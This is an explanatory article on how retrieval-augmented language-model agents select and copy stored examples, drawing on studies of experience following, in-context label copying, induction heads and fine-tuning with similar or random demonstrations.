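# Sensitivity of retrieval-augmented agents to individual stored examples

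## How does an agent act from stored examples?

A retrieval-augmented agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that searches a store of material outside the model before acting. When it receives a task, it retrieves the few stored items that most resemble the task and adds them to the model's input. The store may hold reference documents or a record of the agent's earlier tasks and what it did in each. An agent that uses such a record acts by analogy, roughly repeating what it did on similar tasks, whether or not that worked.

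Stored examples can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. The model completed 29.9% of the tasks without examples and 83.6% when it was given earlier runs of similar chores, with no retraining. They also point out that the test chores closely resemble those in the stored runs, so the 83.6% figure describes an agent that has good matches available. Changing the stored examples changes the agent's behaviour, and sometimes changing a single one is enough.

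For example, a customer-service agent might receive a message about a damaged parcel. It can refund the customer or pass the conversation to a human colleague, and it has a file of earlier conversations to guide its choice.

### One cycle

The store is the agent's *memory bank*, and each item in it is a *record*. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, write the bank as a set of N pairs:

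D = {(q₁, e₁), (q₂, e₂), …, (q_N, e_N)}

Here q is a past task as the agent received it, and e is the execution, or whatever the agent produced in response. For the customer-service agent, q₁ would be an old complaint and e₁ would be how the agent handled it. The *query* is the current task in the form the agent uses to search.

The agent first encodes the query. A neural network called an encoder turns the text into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The agent has already encoded its records, so it only needs to encode the new query. Queries don't have to be text. In AgentDriver, a driving agent that Xiong and colleagues studied, the query combines the car's current state, its goal and its recent path. Agents can also search without embeddings. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of long-term memory in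 AI, separates "sparse" methods, which compare the words in two texts, from "dense" methods, which compare embeddings. It prefers dense methods because they match on meaning and work across text, images and other data.

Next the agent gives every record a *similarity score* against the query. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

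The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the query were (3, 4), which has length 5. A record at (4, 3) also has length 5, and the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96. A record at (4, −3) scores 0 because it is at a right angle to the query. A record at (6, 8) is twice as long as the query but scores 1, because it points the same way and cosine similarity ignores length. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues use the numerator alone, the dot product. On that measure, (6, 8) scores 50, while an exact copy of the query scores 25. The two measures rank records identically when all the stored embeddings have the same length.

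Designers also build scores by hand. Xiong and colleagues' CIC-IoT Agent, which identifies attacks on networks of connected devices, compares traffic measurements one at a time. Values of 80 and 100 differ by 20/100, or 0.2. Categories differ by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The average over all features measures how far apart two situations are. Like the cosine arrangement above, this method compares only the tasks, not the executions, so two old complaints with the same wording get the same score even if one ended well and the other badly.

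The agent then sorts the records by score and keeps the k highest, a step called *top-k retrieval*. The number is often small. Xiong and colleagues used one record for AgentDriver, three for the network agent and four for EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. AgentDriver's designers had originally retrieved three records and asked a language model to pick the most relevant, but Xiong and colleagues dropped that stage to make the runs easier to reproduce. The record at rank k can shape the action, while the record at rank k + 1 has no influence on this decision, even if their scores are almost equal. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that retrieval is not a neutral lookup, because it determines which memories reach the model.

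Suppose k is five for the damaged parcel. The agent retrieves five past cases, with similarities of 0.97, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.80. The closest case ended in a refund. In the other four, the agent passed the customer to a human.

How an agent turns the five cases into one action depends on the kind of agent. A language-model agent places them in the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. A record placed there as an example to follow is called a *demonstration*. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues put the demonstrations in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, and label them as successes or failures when the outcome is known. They retrieve records either once, at the start of a task, or at every step, which allows a new record to enter partway through. Each demonstration's influence on the action depends on how the model processes its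 context. Since no formula in the agent sets this influence, one has to measure it by experiment.

Other agents combine records by open arithmetic. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built a game-playing agent that stores situations together with the total reward that followed each action. In a new situation s, it estimates the value of an action a by averaging over the k most similar stored situations:

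Q̂(s, a) = (1/k) [Q(s₁, a) + … + Q(s_k, a)]

The agent then normally takes the action with the highest estimate. For Atari games, it averaged over 11 stored neighbours (k = 11), which limits the influence of any one odd memory. But when the current situation exactly matched a stored one, the agent used that entry alone. This happened about 10% to 60% of the time, depending on the game. In a three-dimensional maze environment, where the agent almost never met the same view twice, exact matches made up less than 0.1%. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the plain average with a weighted one over 50 neighbours, in which closer entries count for more.

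Finally, the agent acts and may add the new pair (q, e) to the bank. Xiong and colleagues compare several rules: store nothing, store everything, store what a language model judges to be good, or store only what passes a check against the correct answer. Pritzel and colleagues' agent stores every experience and, once its memory is full, overwrites the entry that has gone longest without being retrieved as a neighbour. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues keep the bank read-only. When an agent does store new pairs, its actions become examples for later decisions. If the customer-service agent gives a refund and stores the conversation, it may well retrieve two refunds instead of one for the next customer with a damaged parcel.

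### Where the idea comes from

Acting from stored examples goes back to the nearest-neighbour rule, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced in 1951. The rule labels a new item by finding the most similar item whose label is known and copying that label. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that its error rate is at most twice the Bayes minimum, the lowest error rate that any rule could reach (Cover, 1982, *This Week's Citation Classic*). In that sense, the nearest neighbour contains half of the classification information in an infinite sample.

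Suppose that among items of a certain kind, 90% carry label A and 10% carry label B. The best possible rule always answers A and errs 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule errs whenever the new item and its neighbour carry different labels, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, less than double the best rule's rate. This calculation assumes the neighbour is so close that the same odds apply to both items, which an infinite sample guarantees. An agent that starts with 100 records, as EHRAgent did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, has no such guarantee.

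Case-based reasoning extended the idea from reusing labels to reusing whole solutions. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier, and who reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They add that the resemblance should be in important symptoms, not hair colour. They trace the field to Roger Schank's theory of memory and to CYRUS, Janet Kolodner's program at Yale, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. They divide case-based reasoning into a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. An agent that stores everything it does skips the revise step, in which a proposed solution is tested, and repaired if it fails, before it is stored.

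Some of these older systems also considered how typical a case was of its category, which the cosine scores used in top-k retrieval don't measure. PROTOS, a program by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, sorted the cases in each category by typicality and retrieved the most typical ones when a problem pointed to that category.

A third line of work comes from the study of the brain and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. Researchers had identified two systems that control behaviour, one that plans ahead with a model of the world and one that runs on habit. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, Lengyel and Dayan (2007) argued for another, episodic control, which draws on memories of particular events and should be most useful at the very start of learning. The game-playing agent of Blundell and colleagues used episodic control. It learned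 faster than the standard methods early on in all five Atari games they tried, though some of those methods later overtook it on two of the games. This supports relying on single examples when an agent has little experience, because one good episode may be the best guide available.

The name "retrieval-augmented" comes from question answering. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and achieved the best results at the time on three question-answering tasks. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues borrow this scheme but store episodes instead of documents.

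Documents and episodes influence an agent's actions differently. A document states something, such as that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, and the model still has to work out what to do about it. If the document is false, it misinforms the agent. An episode includes the actions taken, so a bad episode gives the agent a bad action to imitate. Psychologists call the two semantic and episodic memory, and both papers on language-model agents above use these terms. The distinction is less clear in practice. Lin and colleagues note that a stored text may be a fact or a skill, meaning a procedure compiled from several past runs. "Record" here covers both documents and episodes, but most of the evidence about agents copying records concerns episodes.

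### What it means to be sensitive to one record

An agent is sensitive to a record, on a given query, to the extent that its action changes when only that record is added, removed or altered. If A(q, D) is the action the agent takes on query q with memory bank D, its sensitivity to the removal of record r is the difference between A(q, D) and A(q, D without r), also called the *leave-one-out effect*. Language models often choose among outputs at random, so the comparison may have to be between how often the agent takes an action with the record and without it. If an agent took some action in 90 of 100 runs with a record and in 60 of 100 without it, the record's effect would be 30 percentage points.

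When a record is removed, the agent still retrieves the top k, so the record at rank k + 1 enters the list. If the refund case is deleted from the parcel example, a sixth case enters with a similarity of 0.80 or less and its own outcome. Adding a record that scores above 0.80 pushes out the case at the bottom of the list. The effect of altering a record depends on which part is rewritten. Rewriting the old complaint changes where the record ranks, while rewriting the outcome changes what the agent can imitate without affecting the rank, at least when the agent scores records by their tasks.

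An agent's sensitivity to a stored record depends on whether it retrieves the record and how closely it then follows it. Retrieval depends on the query, the score, k and the rest of the bank. Removing a record with a hundred near-duplicates can have little effect because one of them takes its place, but a record alone in its region of the bank has no close substitute. How closely the agent follows a record depends on the model or on the rule that combines the cases. Xiong and colleagues use the term *experience following* for the tendency of outputs to resemble those of closely matching records.

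A stored record affects an agent's actions through retrieval only if the agent retrieves it and it then changes the action. Over many queries, a record that is retrieved one time in ten and changes the action every time it is retrieved will change a tenth of the actions. So will a record that is retrieved on every query and changes the action one time in ten. Someone who wanted to reduce the first record's effect would start by changing how the agent searches its records. For the second record, they would start with the prompt or the rule that combines retrieved records.

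In the parcel example, the agent has already retrieved all five cases. The refund case's similarity score is 0.13 higher than the next one, and the other four scores are within 0.04 of each other. These scores would be the same whether the refund case describes the same situation, which would make a refund right, or records an exception that a manager made without anyone writing down why.

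## How closely do agents follow the record they retrieve?

In the parcel example, the agent found one case that scored 0.97 and four that scored much lower. Whether it gives a refund depends on how strongly the close match pulls its output towards the stored one. For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how closely the new task resembled the retrieved one and how closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The two similarities rose together, which is their main evidence for experience following.

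### The correlation between tasks and outputs

Their three agents write code, plan driving paths and identify network attacks, so each needed its own measures.

| Agent | Test tasks | Records retrieved | How similar are the tasks? | How similar are the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 2,392 | 4 | Highest cosine similarity among the retrieved records | Score from a program that detects copied code |
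| AgentDriver | 2,000 | 1 | Exponential of minus the distance between the two driving situations | exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²), where v₁ and v₂ are paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 1,200 | 3 | Average difference across traffic measurements | Similarity between embeddings of the two answers |

The EHRAgent measurement compares the new code only with the code in the closest record, so it misses any influence from the other three records. The similarity formula for the driving agent gives identical paths a score of 1, paths a distance of 1 apart about 0.37, and paths a distance of 2 apart about 0.02, so only paths that nearly coincide count as similar. The network agent's answer includes both its reasoning and one of 34 attack types, so two answers can look alike partly because the model phrases its reasoning the same way each time.

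All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. When they saved new records as they worked, their outputs became more similar to the stored outputs as their tasks became more similar to the stored tasks. When the driving agent had only its 180 starting records, both similarities stayed low. Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same pattern.

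The driving measure may not show how closely the agent follows the retrieved record, however. The paper's appendix defines output similarity for this agent as a comparison between the predicted path and the "ground-truth" path. If that means the correct path for the current task, the score measures how well the agent drives, and the plot shows only that it drives better when it finds a closer match. The appendix may be loosely worded, since the main text describes a comparison with the retrieved record. The checks on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 use the same agent, so the same uncertainty applies to them.

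Xiong and colleagues published a revised version of their 2025 preprint in July 2026. According to Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, it adds a fourth, artificial agent that predicts the output of a hidden mathematical function from six retrieved examples. The revised version also gives correlation coefficients, which were low only when the memory bank was fixed. Some results changed a lot between versions, so the paper's numbers should be treated with some caution. For example, when the network agent stored only answers that matched the correct one, its accuracy was 63.33% in the preprint and 85.40% in the published paper.

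### Could the outputs match without any copying?

Similar tasks often have similar right answers. For example, two cars travelling at the same speed towards the same goal on a straight road should take nearly the same path. An agent that drove well without using its memory bank would therefore still produce paths like the stored ones, and the match would be closest when the situations were most alike.

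A high correlation doesn't show whether the artificial agent copies the nearest stored answer or infers the rule from all six examples. The hidden function multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the agent can learn about the weights only from its examples. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1. A stored input of (3, 4) then has the answer 10, and a new input of (3, 4.1) has the answer 10.1. An agent that copied the stored answer would output 10, while one that worked out the weights would output 10.1, which is only 0.1 away from the stored answer. Both would succeed, because an error of up to 1 counts as a success.

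The outputs could also match because the same model wrote both. Once an agent saves its own work, its new GPT-4o-mini outputs are compared with earlier ones. A model given two similar tasks will tend to write similar code, including similar mistakes, whether or not it sees the earlier code. The fixed driving bank held reference paths instead of the model's own, which may partly explain why the agent's outputs resembled them less. Ida points out that the correlation was higher when a language model chose which outputs to store, and suggests a loop in which the judge approves an output, the agent imitates it, and the judge approves the imitation. But the judge may just tend to choose outputs typical of such models, which would raise the correlation even if the agent imitated nothing.

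Xiong and colleagues' plots make this harder to determine because each point is a running average over all the tasks so far. Suppose task similarity averages 0.6 and output similarity 0.4 over the first thousand tasks, then 0.9 and 0.6 over the next thousand. The running averages would move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.75, 0.5), which would look like a clear relationship even if, within each thousand, tasks with closer matches produced outputs no closer to the stored ones. Both averages could rise just because the bank was filling up with the model's own work.

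To separate copying from these explanations, a researcher would have to change only the stored output, keeping the current task, the stored task and the model the same. The record would keep its rank because the agent searches by task. If the agent's output then moves towards the new stored output, the record caused the move. For a driving agent, the researcher could shift the stored path two metres to the left. An agent that copies the path fully would also shift by two metres, and one that ignores it wouldn't shift. A shift of half a metre would mean the agent followed a quarter of the change. For the customer-service agent, the researcher could rewrite the old refund as store credit and compare how often the agent offers store credit over a hundred runs with each version of the record.

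Xiong and colleagues came close to this experiment with the driving agent. In one comparison, they kept the retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones, and the agent with the corrected records did better from the start. In another, they added large random errors, with a variance of 5, to the paths in the starting bank and left the bank fixed. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks. The tasks were the same in both comparisons, so the differences can't be explained by similar tasks having similar right answers, and the agent must have been using the paths in its records.

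Both tests measured success, though, and an agent can fail without copying. A path full of random errors might make the model drive badly in some other way. Showing imitation would require measuring whether the agent's errors pointed in the same direction as the errors added to the path. AgentDriver also retrieves only one record, so the tests can't show how much one bad path would matter beside several good ones. The preprint has no matching test for the health-record or network agents, where the evidence for copying is the correlation. These experiments also bear on how errors spread from record to record, which is a separate question from whether the agent uses a record at all.

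### Changing the records on purpose

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered records across a much wider range of agents. They call an agent "faithful" to its experience if changing the experience changes its behaviour. They also distinguish raw records from condensed ones. A raw record is a step-by-step log of what the agent observed, thought and did in a successful run. A condensed record is a summary drawn from past successes and failures, such as a plan or a rule of thumb. In the parcel example, the old conversation with its refund command would be a raw record, and "settle damage complaints quickly" would be a condensed one.

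The researchers altered raw records by deleting the contents but keeping the line that introduced them, shuffling the steps within each log, or swapping in logs from unrelated tasks. They altered condensed records by deleting the contents, garbling important parts such as the actions, substituting generic advice unrelated to the task, or filling the space with symbols such as "%$#&". They also removed each kind of record completely, including its introduction.

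Zhao and colleagues tested four agent designs. ExpeL uses a fixed bank with both kinds of record, and Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works. ReasoningBank gives the model only condensed records, and G-Memory serves several agents working together. Across these designs, they used 13 language models and nine sets of tasks, including household chores in ALFWorld, web browsing, mathematics and factual questions.

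With GPT-4o running ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the raw records sharply reduced success on most tasks. Emptying them or replacing them with unrelated logs reduced it about as much. Removing the condensed records had little or no effect, as did most changes to them. G-Memory showed a similar difference between raw and condensed records on ALFWorld, where disturbing the raw logs lowered performance whether people had selected them or the agents had collected them.

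ReasoningBank has no raw records, so it offers a way to check whether raw records were drawing attention away from the summaries. Removing its summaries lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, so the summaries were useful in some way. But replacing them with garbled summaries, irrelevant ones or strings of symbols did almost no harm, and a few replacements improved results slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit more from the presence or style of a block of text than from its meaning. If so, a drop in success after removing a record isn't enough to show that the agent followed its contents.

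The same difference between raw and condensed records appeared in newer and larger models. The repeat tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B for agents that had both kinds of record, Gemini 3 Pro for ReasoningBank, and GPT-5.2 for G-Memory. ExpeL was also run on six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models completed more tasks but remained much more sensitive to raw records than to summaries, even though each model in ExpeL writes its own summaries and larger models should have had better ones to work from. These repeats make it less likely that the result is specific to GPT-4o, but one team ran them all with one set of interventions, so they would share any flaw in its method.

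Raw records mattered less for factual questions. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 100 questions from each of two datasets that require combining several facts. With intact records, it answered 62 correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 48 on Musique. It answered 63 to 65 and 43 to 47 correctly when the raw records were altered, and 63 to 65 and 44 to 47 when the condensed records were altered. These differences could easily be chance, because a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. The results are consistent with the model being able to answer many of the questions without its records, but they're too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

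These experiments show that many agents need relevant raw records to do well, but they provide less evidence of how closely an agent copies any one record. Replacing every retrieved log with an unrelated one removes useful information and adds a distraction, and either could lower success. None of the changes to raw records replaced a good log with one that used a different but equally workable method for the same task, which would have shown whether the agent switched methods. The researchers also changed the retrieved logs together, so the results don't isolate the effect of a single record.

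### Why a log can matter more than a summary

A log contains the same kind of commands the agent has to produce next, so the agent can reuse them. In a household simulation, these might be the commands to go to the fridge, open it and take out an apple. A summary such as "search the likeliest places first" still leaves the agent to decide where to look, and a capable model might have done that without being told. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that many summaries are too vague to guide behaviour.

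They also examined how models process the two kinds of record. Language models use attention, a mechanism that controls how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. For each attention weight A, the researchers calculated:

A × |∂L/∂A|

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given output, and ∂L/∂A is the rate at which the loss changes as the attention weight A changes. A part of the prompt gets a high score when the model attends to it and the output is sensitive to that attention. Each part's score is an average over its text, so a summary doesn't score lower just because it is short.

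On ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, summaries had low influence scores across the model's layers, whether or not they had been altered. Raw records had a moderate, steady influence, and the agent's history on the current task had the most, especially in later layers. These scores measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the model. This is weaker evidence than changing a record and watching what the agent does, but the two methods gave consistent results here.

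Agents don't always ignore retrieved summaries, and they sometimes follow them too closely. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that ReasoningBank completed without summaries but failed with them. Among these failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, the agent was distracted from its goal in 45.2%, relied on wrong assumptions from the summary in 32.3%, and jumped to conclusions in 22.6%. When it relied on wrong assumptions, the agent sometimes followed an outdated pattern from the summary instead of checking the current page.

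An average success rate can hide a summary's effect on individual tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a summary makes the agent succeed at 8 it would have failed and fail at 8 it would have completed. The success rate stays the same, although the summary changed the outcome of 16 tasks. A researcher would need to repeat each task several times with and without the summary to tell such effects from chance.

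The difference between logs and summaries matters for the design of memory banks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, warns that agents tend to follow successful logs even when a small change in context makes those logs unsuitable. It favours extracting general lessons from groups of similar logs. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this could reduce copying, but that the agent may make little use of the lessons. If the customer-service agent kept only the lesson "settle damage complaints quickly", it would be less likely to repeat a manager's unexplained exception, but it could lose the details of a refund that was handled correctly.

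## Why does a language model copy the example closest to its task?

Zhao and colleagues' experiments didn't isolate the effect of a single close record, but researchers have studied it in a simpler task. A language model reads a few labelled examples, such as product reviews marked "great" or "terrible", and then labels a new one. Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about whether wrong labels matter.

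### When wrong labels do harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, much less than expected if the models were learning the task from the labels. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source often lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the models could largely do these tasks already, and that demonstrations mainly show what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and what format to use.

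In *Z-ICL*, much of the same team (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) gave the model GPT-J either random demonstrations or the nearest neighbours of each test review, measured by embedding similarity. Random labels again hurt performance only a little when the demonstrations were random, but much more when they were nearest neighbours. The researchers proposed that a model's answer is strongly biased towards the label on any demonstration that closely resembles the test input, which they call the *copying effect*.

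In one illustration of this copying, the model labels a review that says a player may be cool but isn't worth the price. The second of the three demonstrations in the prompt also complains that a player isn't worth its price. The model answers "great" when that demonstration is labeled "great" and "terrible" when it is labeled "terrible". The third demonstration is labeled "terrible" both times, so the model isn't just repeating the latest label. But changing the second label also changes the majority label among the three, so the model could be following the majority.

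A stronger test includes an exact copy of the review being classified among the demonstrations. The paper usually uses 16 demonstrations, and one label among 16 can create or break a tie but can't reverse a majority. GPT-J repeated the copy's label in 90.8% of cases when that label was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

Some of these matches aren't copying, because a model that ignored the identical review would still often give the right answer. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose GPT-J repeats the label in a share c of cases, whether the label is right or wrong, and otherwise gives an answer of its own that is right with probability a. With two possible labels:

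c + (1 − c)a = 0.908

c + (1 − c)(1 − a) = 0.739

Adding the two lines gives 1 + c = 1.647, so GPT-J would be copying in about 65% of cases. The same calculation gives 76% for GPT-NeoX.

These percentages describe two early open models, and current models may behave differently. They also depend on an unusual scoring method. Lyu and colleagues measured how probable the review's text was after each label, rather than how probable each label was after the review. A review that has already appeared after "terrible" in the prompt becomes much easier to predict after "terrible" again. An agent reads the task first and then writes an action, which is the opposite order, so it might copy more or less often.

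Other results in the same paper suggest that copying also happens in the usual direction, when a model predicts labels directly. The researchers built demonstrations from ordinary sentences with random labels, which can't teach a model which label is right. GPT-J scored 65.2% on customer reviews when the demonstrations used the sentences nearest to the test input. Its score rose to 78.8% when the researchers replaced each nearest sentence with the one beside it in the source text and wrote the demonstration labels as "good" and "bad", so that the model couldn't repeat the exact words it had to choose between. With both changes, scores rose by 4 to 17 points on all five sets of reviews with two labels, but fell from 32.3% to 20.5% on a set of tweets.

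### One match and four matches

Even an exact match in the prompt doesn't always determine the model's answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested several Llama and Falcon models on film reviews. In prompts with 10 examples, they included the test review and its label either once or four times. They tried this with ordinary labels, with "positive" and "negative" swapped throughout, and with arbitrary labels.

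A single copy raised accuracy for the swapped and arbitrary labels, but not to 100%. It didn't help with the ordinary labels, where accuracy was already high. Four copies brought accuracy to 100% for every set of labels. Kossen and colleagues concluded that the models don't follow the nearest-neighbour rule, and that a single example has only limited influence.

This is compatible with the copying effect. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also failed to repeat a wrong label on an identical review in 26% and 18% of cases. The two experiments also measure different things, because every example in the version with swapped labels followed the same swap. A model could have worked out the swap from the other examples and answered correctly without using the match.

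A model's original training seems to limit how far it follows its examples. When Kossen and colleagues swapped the labels on every example and used as many examples as would fit, LLaMA-2-70B was only 2 points less accurate on film reviews than with ordinary labels. On news articles, where they rotated the names of four topics, it was 51 points less accurate. Original training may also explain why the models in the identical-review test repeated right labels more often than wrong ones.

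Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that labels matter little, pointing out that Min and colleagues used only 16 examples and mostly smaller models. With as many examples as would fit in the prompt, random labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on all nine of their tasks, by 3.6 to 34.8 points. But the model's accuracy on film reviews stayed fairly steady until more than half the examples had random labels. This helps explain why one wrong label can have a large effect when it is on the closest example, even though many correct labels can offset it when it is on a randomly chosen one.

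In the parcel example, only the refund case is a very close match, so the model might still follow the four weaker matches and pass the customer to a human. If near-copies affect the model as exact copies do, four almost identical refund conversations would make a refund much more likely. An agent that stores its own work could accumulate conversations like these.

### How attention finds a match

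Language models have a mechanism that could produce this copying. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, units that apply attention separately. Lyu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who identified *induction heads*, which find earlier tokens similar to the current one and copy what came next. If "Nora Lind" appears early in a text and "Nora" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lind" more probable as the next word.

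*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) divides this copying into two operations. Suppose a simplified prompt reads "damaged refund, late human, damaged", and the model has to supply the next word.

1. A head in an early layer makes each token draw on the one before it. The model's internal representation of "refund" now includes the fact that it followed "damaged", and the representation of "human" includes the fact that it followed "late".
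2. A head in a later layer compares the final "damaged" with this stored information. "Refund" matches best and receives the largest share of the attention, which makes the model more likely to output it.

The match doesn't have to be exact. If the last word were "broken", the second head could still find "refund", as long as the model represents "broken" and "damaged" in similar ways.

Storing what came before each token and searching that stored information are hard to learn because neither improves predictions without the other. Bratulić and colleagues argue that exact copies in the training data solve this problem because identical items are easy to recognise. Once the search works, storage improves predictions, so the model can learn that step too.

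The researchers tested this by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. In 90% of the sequences, the examples included the ninth image's label. In one version, three of the eight images came from the same class as the ninth, and in another, those three were exact copies of the ninth image. They then tested the model on classes it had never seen, which it could label only by using the examples.

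On handwritten characters, the model learned to use the examples in both versions, but this ability was stronger and lasted longer with exact copies. One copy in a sequence was enough. On three harder sets of images, the model learned to use the examples only with exact copies. The attention patterns also fit the explanation, as one head attended to the previous token and another linked the final image to the labels of similar images.

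Ordinary text repeats many words and phrases exactly, and Bratulić and colleagues think this helps language models learn to search for earlier matches and copy from them. If so, removing the search that leads a model to repeat a wrong label would also stop it from using a correct example of something new.

This mechanism fits the results on reviews. Four copies of a review give the second head four places to find the same label. When the label "great" is changed to "good", copying it no longer produces an allowed answer. But the evidence is indirect, because Lyu and colleagues measured copying only through the model's answers. Also, each image in the GPT-2 experiment was a single token, while a review has many tokens that the model must combine before comparing it with another review. A more direct test would switch off a language model's induction heads and check whether it still repeated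 the label on an identical review.

### Training on similar or random examples

Later training can change how much a model uses a close example. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models, which means they trained existing models further on a particular task. Their main task was translating English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian, with up to five translated sentences in the prompt as examples. They compared three ways of choosing these examples during training:

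- **Random:** they picked the examples without looking at the sentence to translate.
- **Similar:** they picked the examples whose wording was closest to that sentence.
- **Mixed:** half the prompts had random examples, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. Some of the random and similar prompts also included a paraphrase of the sentence with its correct translation.

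Models trained with random examples learned to rely very little on examples in the prompt. Their translations were about equally good whether or not the prompt contained a close example. When it did, they performed worse than models fine-tuned without examples. This agrees with an older result from Min and colleagues, whose model MetaICL was also trained on prompts with random examples. Random labels lowered its scores by less than 1 point.

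Models trained with similar examples made good use of close matches but usually did worse without them. They also sometimes copied an irrelevant example word for word. One model, asked to translate a sentence about side effects in clinical trials into Lithuanian, gave the translation of an example about the lactose in a tablet. Another, asked to translate a sentence about an Iraq Study Group report into Tamil, gave the translation of an example about a fire at an Iraqi prison, although the two sentences shared only the word "Iraq". Models with mixed training tried to translate the right sentence in both cases.

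Malu and colleagues measured this blind copying by putting a paraphrase of the test sentence in the prompt and shuffling the translations so that every example had the wrong one. Their copy score measures how closely the output matches a translation attached to any example other than the paraphrase. The score fell during training with random or mixed examples. It was higher after training with similar examples, but the increase was mild and inconsistent.

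In the shuffled prompts, a model that looks for the closest example will output the translation attached to the paraphrase, even though that translation is wrong. This is the desired behaviour on this test because the model has used similarity to choose its example, so the copy score doesn't measure the copying effect. Mixed training preserved or strengthened the ability to choose examples by similarity. It may therefore help an agent ignore irrelevant records, but nothing in the results suggests it would stop an agent from following a wrong record that closely matches its task. Training with random examples might reduce that risk but make good records less useful.

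Malu and colleagues credit part of the benefit to having close and unrelated examples in the same prompt, but one of their comparisons gives this little support. When they left out the paraphrases, on the tasks they compared, a mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts worked as well as putting both kinds of example in each prompt. They suggest that the all-similar prompts may already have contained examples at different distances from the test sentence.

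### The closest example or the latest one

A model may also repeat a label because it came last. Kossen and colleagues gave models examples with ordinary labels followed by an equal number with swapped labels, and then tried the reverse order. The models' answers tended to follow whichever labelling rule came later.

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, proposes a measure of this tendency for models that take both images and text. The *copy rate* is the share of answers that match the label of the most recent demonstration:

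copy rate = Pr(ŷ = y_K)

Here ŷ is the model's answer and y_K is the label of the last of K demonstrations. The formula doesn't include how closely that demonstration resembles the test image. The rate also needs a baseline, because even a model that always answers correctly will match the last demonstration's label about 25% of the time if the task has four equally common classes and the examples come in random order.

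Rostami found that examples can make these models much less accurate and links this to copying the latest label. Qwen2-VL-2B sorted photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy with no examples and 43% after one correctly labelled example. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stayed at 96% when given more examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% after a few examples and then partly recovered, but this was one run on at most 40 images. A model that always repeated the latest label would be expected to score about 25%, not 12%, though chance could explain the difference in such a small test.

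Most of Qwen2-VL-2B's drop in performance came with the first example. A single example is both the closest and the latest, so this drop can't show whether the model favors close examples or recent ones.

The same problem arises when an agent lists its records from least to most similar, because the most similar record then comes last. A researcher could separate the effects of position and similarity, starting by moving the refund case to different positions in the prompt. Suppose the customer-service agent gives a refund in 80 of 100 runs when that case is last and in 55 when it is first, a difference of 25 percentage points due to position. The researcher could then replace the last case with a refund case from a less similar complaint. If refunds fell from 80 to 60, the original case's greater similarity would account for the 20 lost refunds. Reordering the records could reduce the effect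 of position, but the agent would still be sensitive to the refund case's similarity.

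## How much weight does one case get when several are combined?

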